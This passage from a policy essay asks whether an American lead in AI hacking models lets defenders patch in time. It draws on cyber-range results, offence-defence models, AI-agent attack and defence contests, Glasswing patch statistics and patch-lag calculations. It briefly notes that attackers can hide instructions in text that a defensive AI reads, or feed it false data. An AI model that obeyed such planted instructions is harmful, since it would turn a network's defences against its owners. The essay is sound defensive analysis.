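Closed models had meanwhile improved. A week earlier, AISI had published results for newer OpenAI models on Zero Energy, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as a company network whose design had passed a security review. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to build it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five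 hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Twelve successes in twelve attempts against none in twelve is far too large a difference to be luck. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards were off, so a member of the public would not get the same performance.

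Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind the closed frontier. In the summer of 2026 the best open-weight model was about as good as Opus 4.6, which could rarely exploit the flaws it found. By December anyone could download a model that can take over a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the delay stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability will appear between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier in 2027.

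These simulated networks, like the earlier one, have no active defenders, so the results are a weak guide to attacks on well-defended targets. This matters less when comparing American and Chinese models, because both face the same easy conditions, though one country's models might cope better with active defenders.

### What a month of lead is worth

Months are the right unit for the US lead when the question is whether a hospital can finish its repairs in time, but they are a poor measure of how much better the American model is, because the same number of months means a bigger gap in ability when models are improving faster.

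METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If both countries improve at that pace, the leading country's models can complete tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long as its rival's can, where L is the lead in months. A seven-month lead then means tasks almost four times as long, and an 18-month lead means tasks 32 times as long.

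Suppose the best Chinese model can complete half of the attacks that would take an expert 20 hours. With a seven-month lead, the best American model could do the same for attacks that take 77 hours, and with an 18-month lead, for attacks that take 640 hours, or 16 working weeks.

METR's pace may not apply to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, but AISI could not tell whether they had started a new one. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus, working with ten security professionals, found a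 doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

How many times longer the leader's tasks are, at each pace:

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months (METR, mostly software) | Doubling every 4.7 months (AISI, hacking) | Doubling every 5.7 months (Lyptus, hacking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 18 months | 32 | 14 | 8.9 |

On any of these estimates, the 18-month lead that McGuire hopes for would be much larger than today's. It is about two and a half times as long as a seven-month lead, but the difference in ability would grow by much more than that. A better American model could also find flaws that the Chinese one would miss for a long time, but neither advantage would help a hospital that has not installed its patches.

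The conversion also casts some doubt on the idea that China has been catching up. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the 2025 gap of six to ten months meant that US models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as Chinese models could. If hacking ability now doubles every 3.6 months, a gap of four to seven months means tasks 2.2 to 3.8 times as long. The gap in months would then have narrowed mostly because both sides are progressing faster. Chinese models would reach each level sooner but remain almost as far behind in ability. The shorter gap is still bad for defenders because it gives them fewer months to prepare.

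### Models that outsiders have not tested

The pace may be faster still inside the companies. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. So America's lead could be longer in unreleased models than in released ones. A longer lead would help defenders only once they could use those models.

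Unreleased Chinese models matter more for the first premise. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. Moonshot says this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above Kimi K3's 33%. Moonshot must therefore have had a version that scored 90.5%, so the model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests was probably not the most capable at hacking that Moonshot had built. Someone with the published weights and a collection of exploits could also try to train the missing skill back in.

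A release date also doesn't show when a company first had the model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of offering them through its own service, but it has not said how long it had already been using them. And if Chinese labs are keeping their best models private, as Anthropic suspects, AISI's and CAISI's tests would not cover them.

McGuire's estimate of six to eight months is therefore near the top of the range that the hacking tests support, and Bessent's estimate of three to six months fits the tests about as well. Both are estimates of when a capability becomes public. American defenders may have less time against Chinese intelligence, but the public evidence does not show how much less.

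## Whether the better model helps the defender or the attacker

McGuire's second premise is that whoever has the better model first can repair its systems before others attack. A seven-month lead would be worth little if better models made breaking in much easier but keeping intruders out only slightly easier.

Researchers discuss this in terms of the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If a bank spends $1 million on security and thieves need $3 million to get past it, the ratio is 3 to 1. If AI then halves the thieves' costs, the ratio drops to 1.5 to 1 and the balance moves towards attack. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as this kind of cost ratio for armies trying to take territory. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown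 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that the term can also refer to how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. These measures can move in opposite directions, for example if attacks become cheaper but do less damage.

The balance between attack and defence determines who gains if both sides get the same better model, while the lead determines how long one side has it alone. The United States would hardly need a lead if equal models strongly favoured defenders, and a lead might not be enough if they strongly favoured attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from biology, where even a very capable protein-predicting model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. A lead in hacking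 ability matters most between these extremes. The leader also has to use the better model for defence. American spies could use it to break into Chinese networks, but that would not fix flaws in an American hospital's software.

### Two sides searching for the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender misses any given flaw with probability (N − D)/N, so the number of zero-days the attacker can expect to have is

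A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws. In the last column, the defender has a lead, which means it finds twice as many flaws as the attacker until none are left.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Expected zero-days if the defender finds equally many | Expected zero-days if the defender finds twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
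| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker and defender have equal tools, improving those tools helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so most of the flaws the attacker finds are still unfixed. Once the defender has found nearly all of the flaws, the attacker has almost none left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automated flaw-finding to favour attackers at first and defenders later, if everything else stayed the same.

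The value of a lead also depends on how thorough the search is. When the attacker finds one flaw, doubling the number the defender finds cuts the expected zero-days only from 0.9 to 0.8. When the attacker finds five, it cuts them from 2.5 to zero. So a lead would protect much better if American models came close to finding every flaw that matters.

The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe checked that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, defenders do even better, because a flaw that both sides know about is not a zero-day. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND suggested that such overlap was rare but did not settle the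 matter. Overlap may be more common with automated tools. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, but one coincidence is weak evidence.

Withers (2025) asks in the CNAS report *Tipping the Scales* whether a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one would. If it does, a weaker Chinese model will find no remaining flaws in code that Americans have checked and repaired with the best model. But if a weaker model sometimes finds flaws that a stronger one misses, as happens among human researchers, some zero-days will remain however large the US lead is. A test that only counts the flaws each model finds cannot answer the question.

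Defenders also have to find most of the flaws. Withers doubts that they can, arguing that complex software will have a practically inexhaustible supply of flaws as long as companies write it the way they do now. Companies also keep writing more software, increasingly with AI, and CSIS cites experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of the code it writes. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that the long run clearly favours defenders only if they find flaws faster than developers add them.

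The formula also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as a defender finds it, a simplification that matters more for hospitals than for software companies. The Chinese state-linked hackers in the FBI's October advisory used vulnerabilities that had been public for years, and the formula does not count these.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which the balance can move the other way. Its key quantity is how much an extra unit of AI spending by the attacker increases insecurity, compared with how much an extra unit by the defender reduces it. The more AI the defender deploys, the more the attacker gains by undermining it, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by spending more. Attackers can undermine defensive AI by hiding instructions in text it reads or by feeding it false data, as CSIS describes. They could also trick a system that automatically cuts off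 suspicious users into locking out the company's own staff. These attacks threaten AI that guards a live network more than AI that a developer uses to check code before release.

### What each side has in its favour

A software maker knows its own code, which helps with repairs. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), telling AI agents where in the code to look raised their repair scores in three of five test environments and made no difference in the other two. But anyone can read the code of open-source software such as PHP or Linux. Murphy and Stone (2025) write in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that an attacker who can afford a lot of computing power might even understand parts of a small project better than the volunteers who maintain it.

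Developers can also check code before they release it, an advantage attackers don't have. In 2024 Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was fixed before release. Murphy and Stone expect such checks to favour defence eventually, but in 2025 they thought the benefit was still small because most of the code in use had already been released. Models have since become good at finding flaws in old code too, as the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw shows, though someone still has to fix the flaws they find.

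Attackers have an advantage because they may need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. The advantage is smaller against a well-run company network than against a single program, because an intruder in a network usually has to get through several layers without setting off an alarm. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether models could turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. With standard protections switched off and two hours per case, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120. Switching the protections on greatly reduced the success rates, but not to zero.

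*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a layered defence in which the chance of a breach depends on how quickly defenders detect an intruder compared with how quickly the intruder gets past each layer. In this model, a small change in relative speed has as much effect as an enormous change in the number of attacks. Defenders can slow intruders down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting data transfers or locking accounts. Attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid detection.

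Patches help attackers by revealing the flaws they fix, and AI has made it much faster to use that information. RAND's 2017 study found that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes how, by 2025, one of its authors could exploit several serious published flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the public descriptions and the history of changes to the code. A patch can also hint at similar flaws nearby. In 2025, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in its file-sharing program SharePoint, Chinese state hackers were attacking through a similar flaw that it had not patched. A company with a better model than its attackers have could look for related flaws before it publishes the first fix.

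Withers worried that the cost of running the best models would put defenders at a disadvantage, because a defender has to check everything, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. This is less of a problem for widely used software, because one search can protect millions of users. A large company or a government can easily afford a search like Anthropic's of OpenBSD, though a volunteer project might not be able to. Company networks differ, so each has to be tested separately. But GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest network were cheap enough that a company could pay for that kind of test regularly. For networks of that size, at least, cost now looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2025.

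At the time, Withers thought that AI helped defenders on balance, because it can watch a whole network around the clock and respond as fast as an automated attack. AI that could carry out an entire attack alone was still speculative. Seven months later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack. Attackers can now automate the whole job too, so speed alone no longer gives defenders an advantage.

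### Contests between AI agents

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents as attackers and defenders in 23 live matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to defend their own machine and break into the other. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defence, all running Claude Sonnet 4, so the matches gave 46 results for each role. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent started with only the other machine's address.

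| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The attacker gets in | 28.3% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender patches a flaw and the service stays fully available | 23.9% |
| The same, and the attacker never gets in | 15.2% |

Defenders did clearly better than attackers under the loosest definition of a successful defence. But they often broke something while patching, for example by changing settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. If a defence counts only when the service stays up, the difference between the two sides' success rates is small enough to be chance. There were too few matches to show that the sides are equal, because the true difference could be anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

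The definitions are also hard to compare. Patching one flaw may not keep an attacker out if the machine has another, so the first definition overstates the defender's success. The strictest one counts a success for the defender even when the attacker would have failed anyway.

The success rates are out of date, since Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents, and 15 minutes was too short for many attacks that needed several steps. The two lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. But the definition of success matters just as much with newer models. A hospital that fixes a server but loses access to its patient records for a day has hurt itself, while an attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again. Withers likewise argues that unreliable AI is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers.

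Heldt and colleagues gave three newer AI systems the same 209 known flaws and asked each system both to exploit and to repair them.

| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than the older GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more, even though 31 remained unrepaired. On this test, the better OpenAI model helped attackers much more than defenders. The flaws were public, however, so the models' training data may have included some of the exploits and fixes.

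To avoid that problem, the researchers also tested seven systems in five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. In the most lopsided case, attack averaged 0.60 out of 1 and repair 0.08. Attack and repair have different success criteria, so their scores are only roughly comparable. The researchers also chose software they knew well rather than a random sample. Repair did better in separate tests on cryptographic software. Whether attack or repair does better therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of flaw.

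In the private tests, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.52 and 0.59 at attack, close to the 0.60 of Anthropic's Opus 5. All three did much worse at repair. These averages are uncertain because there were only nine or ten comparisons per model, but an attacker might lose little on such tasks by using a Chinese model instead of a US one.

Some repairs also stop one attack but not another. In 92 of 524 tests (18%), a different exploit worked after the first had stopped working. Some of these tests may have been run before the defender had finished the repair, so the failure rate for finished repairs could be lower.

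### When defenders had the better model first

Unlike these contests, Project Glasswing gave defenders a better model than attackers had, as far as the public knows. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms had already barred from its models. These firms could still use other AI, so the study measures the effect of having a better model, which is close to what McGuire's premise is about.

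Firms with access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to firms without it. They disclosed about two and a half times as many serious ones and took no longer to fix the flaws that people reported to them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' disclosed vulnerabilities within a month. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when the firm disclosed it fell by about 70%. Compared with large firms outside China, the drop was about 60%.

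Much of this fall comes from the rise in disclosures. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the exploited share halves. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws. The study is therefore good evidence that the firms found many flaws that attackers were not using, and that disclosing them did not lead to a wave of attacks. It does not show that attackers succeeded less often. Removing those flaws may still prevent attacks later, once attackers have models that could have found them.

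Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Mosk also cannot tell whether users installed the patches. The evidence therefore supports McGuire's second premise for large software makers repairing their own products, but not yet for the organisations that use those products.

After the launch, independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, shifted their attention to other companies' software. Those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This helps the other companies because these researchers report what they find. Criminals might also shift their attention to those companies, which would leave companies without the best model worse off.

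### Organisations that adopt defences late

All of this assumes that defenders are trying to protect their systems. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations make little or no effort to do so. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

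Such neglect could be a reasonable gamble while skilled hackers were scarce. Vulnerable companies far outnumbered the people able to attack them, so most escaped. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection. It reduces the human work in each attack, allows less skilled people to attack, and makes it harder for police to identify the attackers. Attacking a small firm then becomes worth a hacker's time, even if AI has improved the best available defences as much as it has improved attacks.

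A better model might have helped little against two attacks in 2017, because patches already existed for the flaws they exploited. WannaCry, which spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and cost over $4 billion, began two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In the other attack, the credit agency Equifax lost the records of about 148 million Americans. Its staff had patched most systems within days but missed an old web application. Equifax had not followed an earlier audit's instructions to keep an accurate inventory of its systems and automate its patching.

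AI could also have helped Equifax by finding the forgotten application from network traffic and logs, and Murphy and Stone count such inventories of a company's systems among the benefits for defenders. But every company's network is different, so each has to pay for its own installation, and the companies furthest behind have the least money and staff for it. Murphy and Stone expect many to invest only after a damaging attack, when other companies may be trying to hire the same few specialists.

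This argument dates from August 2025, and its prediction of cheap attacks has partly come true. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it to attack a small company network cheaply. Damage may not have risen as much as the ability to cause it, since even the PHP flaw did less harm than many feared.

### Which defenders gain most

Companies that write widely used software and can update it themselves, such as cloud providers and browser makers, benefit most from a better model. They know the code, can check new versions before release, and employ people who can tell whether a fix works. If updates install automatically, their customers also benefit without needing the model or much expertise.

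Open-source projects could gain almost as much, because a repair to one library protects every product that includes the new version. But a small group of volunteers may not have time to check a large number of reports. CSIS wants Congress to fund this work and to help small businesses and local utilities.

Organisations that run their own unusual systems gain less. According to CSIS, the strongest results for AI that monitors and repairs networks still come from controlled tests and pilot projects. A mistaken repair to a power station can do as much harm as an attack. Utilities with old control equipment gain least from an American lead, because some of the companies that made it no longer exist, and there may be nobody to write a patch even if a frontier model finds a flaw.

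## Whether defenders can fix flaws before the lead runs out

McGuire's third premise is that defenders will repair their systems while the lead lasts. Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a test of this. Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a seven-month lead that began then would have ended in early November. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed about 6,000 flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws it had reported.

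### From a suspected flaw to a patch

By late May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow this part of Glasswing because Anthropic publishes how many flaws reach each stage. For serious flaws, meaning those rated high or critical, the figures on 22 May were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model reports a flaw and rates it serious | 6,202 |
| People check the flaw | 1,752 |
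| They confirm that it is real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reports a serious flaw to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 |

Only 1.2% of the suspected flaws had a patch, mostly because people had checked just 28% of them. One of six security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, has to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. Anthropic then looks for an existing fix and writes a report. About 91% of the checked flaws were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 reported flaws. Some of the 530 had been assessed only by the model, because some maintainers ask for unchecked reports. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them.

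Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the usual 90-day wait before publication. Anthropic had probably not counted every patch, because maintainers do not announce them all. Maintainers also already had more reports than they could handle, so some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Later figures show that the 90-day window explains only part of the shortfall. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of any severity, of which 97 had patches, according to a message by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 oldest reports, 61% of those reports still had no known patch after more than five months. Anthropic had sent most of those reports unchecked, so some are probably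 false alarms that need no patch.

Between late May and early November, maintainers patched about 100 of these flaws a month, while Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month. Patching barely sped up during that time.

Checking suspected flaws is also slow. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 of them and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This shortens Anthropic's queue by giving maintainers more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had gone through 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine still needed a decision. Curl is one of 680 projects and may not be typical, but other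 maintainers have similar complaints. Górny (2026) writes in *The next circle of security hell* that "everyone and their chatbot became security researchers" and that maintainers must also check whether each proposed fix is valid and breaks nothing else.

In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and in August it put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, according to The Next Web (2026).

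### Why Firefox did better

In a single Firefox release in April, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes across all releases that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla does not claim to have found every flaw.

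More than 100 people contributed code, and many worked long days. Mozilla had also built a system for handling what the model found. Each copy of the model searches one file and has to produce a test that triggers the suspected flaw, which filters out most false alarms. The system also removes duplicates and tracks each flaw until a fix ships.

Mozilla built this system with Claude Opus 4.6 and says that switching to a better model is easy once the system exists. Mythos Preview found far more flaws than Opus 4.6 had, so early access clearly helped. But Mozilla could use Mythos Preview so quickly because it had already built the system with a publicly available model.

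Anthropic says that companies using its Claude Security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says they were fast mainly because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so they may matter less than the 75 serious ones patched in open-source projects. Still, having staff who can change the code seems to matter at least as much as having the strongest model.

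### What the critics make of the figures

In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Mozilla's total "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). But in June, he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", because almost none of the flaws had patches and Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

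Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Its public ledger contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the roughly 30,000 unreviewed findings are real.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts only the 217 ledger entries marked "fixed", 15 of them since September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a patch, even if the maintainers never replied. That total was 421 in early September, so Anthropic has counted 208 new patches since then. VulnCheck's figure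 of 15 therefore makes progress look much slower than it probably was.

Garrity (2026), who produced VulnCheck's analyses, raises stronger objections in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which found that Anthropic's public lists were inconsistent. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The dispute over how to count fixes matters less for McGuire's premise, because by either count only a small share of the reported flaws (4% or 12%) had a patch seven months after the launch.

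By November Anthropic had marked about 1,650 ledger entries as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck says other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Some duplicates could also be repeats among Anthropic's own findings. If VulnCheck is right, the software's users still got the fixes, but separate searches often find the same flaws, so attackers may find some of those still waiting to be fixed.

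VulnCheck also knows of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the others were very useful to attackers. But attacks would also be rare if patches worked, and the figure leaves out unpublished flaws. Attackers use only a small share of known flaws anyway, as Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found at Microsoft in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*. Patching 12% of flaws could therefore prevent a lot of harm or very little, depending on which flaws are patched.

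### From a patch to a protected system

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it. Sometimes the fix never reaches the version people run. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in the main code but not in a released version. These gaps used to be hard to find, but now both defenders and attackers can find them easily.

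Organisations typically take months to install security updates. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for others. The data are from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so the pace may have changed. Organisations also have more updates to install now, as Microsoft has since broken its record for the number of security updates three months in a row.

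Attackers can be much faster. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) examined 332 flaws that attackers had used and found that attacks on 36% of them began within a day of publication. Attackers also use old flaws. Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) reports that 47% of the flaws on a list of exploited flaws kept by the American cyber defence agency CISA were added more than a year after publication. That share overstates the delay, because CISA started the list in 2021 and added many older flaws. But organisations still need to install urgent patches within hours, as well as those they have put off for years.

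### An illustration: longer leads and faster patching

The following example is a simplification with partly invented numbers. Suppose a new model reveals a set of flaws, patches are available at once, and half of the systems that are still exposed get them every *h* months. If the adversary gets an equally good model after *L* months, the share of systems still exposed at that point is

2^(−L/h)

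Moody's median suggests that *h* is around three months. The last two columns assume that owners of 20% of systems never install the patches.

| Half of the exposed systems get patched every | Exposed after 7 months | Exposed after 18 months | After 7 months, if 20% never patch | After 18 months, if 20% never patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 0% | 21% | 20% |
| 3 months | 20% | 2% | 36% | 21% |
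| 8 months | 55% | 21% | 64% | 37% |
| 12 months | 67% | 35% | 73% | 48% |
| 36 months | 87% | 71% | 90% | 77% |

Extending the lead from seven months to 18 helps most when halving takes about eight months. It then protects another third of all systems.

Only the ratio of *L* to *h* matters in this formula, so extending the lead from seven months to 18 has the same effect as patching 2.6 times as fast. For slow organisations that take 12 months to halve their exposed share, the longer lead cuts that share from 67% to 35%. Patching at the ordinary three-month pace would cut it to 20% without any extra lead.

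Organisations that already halve their exposure every three months would have to halve it every five weeks to match the effect of an 18-month lead. A power company that can only update its control systems during planned shutdowns may not be able to do that, so a longer lead would help it more than trying to fix flaws faster.

If the 20% who never patch did so at the same three-month pace as others, the share still exposed after seven months would fall from 36% to 20%. Extending the lead by eleven months instead would have about the same effect, cutting the share to 21%.

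#### Patches that take time to write

Patches take time to write. PHP's developers needed 71 days to prepare theirs. With that delay, a seven-month lead leaves 34% of systems exposed at the three-month pace, compared with 20% if patches were available at once. An 18-month lead leaves 3% exposed. Delays in writing patches therefore make a longer lead more valuable. If developers take longer than the lead to write a patch, every system is still exposed when the adversary catches up. That would have happened with most of the flaws Anthropic reported if the lead had ended in November.

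#### New flaws with every model

Suppose a better model appears every six months, each reveals an equally large batch of new flaws, and the adversary gets each model seven months after it appears. At the three-month pace, when the adversary gets the newest model, 20% of systems are exposed to the newest batch of flaws and 5% are still exposed to the previous one. Across all batches, the average system lacks patches for the equivalent of about a quarter of one batch. At the 12-month pace, it lacks patches for 2.3 batches, because new flaws are revealed before owners have patched the old ones. An 18-month lead would reduce that to 1.2 batches at the same pace.

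An organisation that patches slowly is therefore always behind, and one that never patches accumulates the flaws from every batch. If batches get bigger, patching could also slow down. Developers can reduce the need for patching by changing a program's design so that a whole kind of attack stops working. Mozilla had done this to block a route that researchers used to break out of Firefox's protections. Mythos Preview tried the same route many times and failed, although Mozilla had never fixed the individual flaws along it.

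Real patching doesn't follow a neat curve like this, because the systems left until last are usually the hardest to update. A low average can also be misleading. Even if only one server in 64 is exposed (the 2% in the table), a company with 50 independently patched servers has slightly more than a 50% chance that at least one of them is exposed.

### The PHP emergency

Some defenders can move much faster when the danger is well known. After the PHP flaws leaked on 20 October 2026, the official advice was to take websites offline until the patch came out. Companies and governments took down hundreds of sites the next day (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

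One team updated more than 300 websites within 24 hours. It already had a list of the PHP version on every server and tools for automatic updates, according to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), which recommends one such tool. Other operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Servers running PHP 8.1 or older were harder to fix, because those versions no longer get normal updates and the developers published only minimal source-code fixes for three of them. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office equipment.

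Few break-ins are known. This fits Whittaker's view that a wave of mass hacks was "largely averted" better than the claim that the exploit "ravages servers", which appears in the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

Defenders patched quickly, but in the second week Sanabria thought they had also been lucky so far, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and none of the public exploits seemed to work. Two security firms apparently had working exploits but kept them private. According to Deniz, a researcher broke into a deliberately unpatched server in about 19 hours and then published a demonstration exploit. Nine days after the patch, millions of installations were still potentially affected. If a model that anyone could download had been able to write a reliable exploit that week, the damage might have been much greater.

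In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The effort was probably worthwhile for flaws in such widely used software, but defenders cannot repeat it for thousands of other flaws. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that PHP has a small security team of volunteers and paid contractors, one of whom must read each report and try to reproduce the flaw before the team decides on it. The PHP Foundation wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for more of this work.

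### Break-ins that patches do not stop

A patch doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a real password. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two hacking groups working for the Chinese state, have relied heavily on logging in this way.

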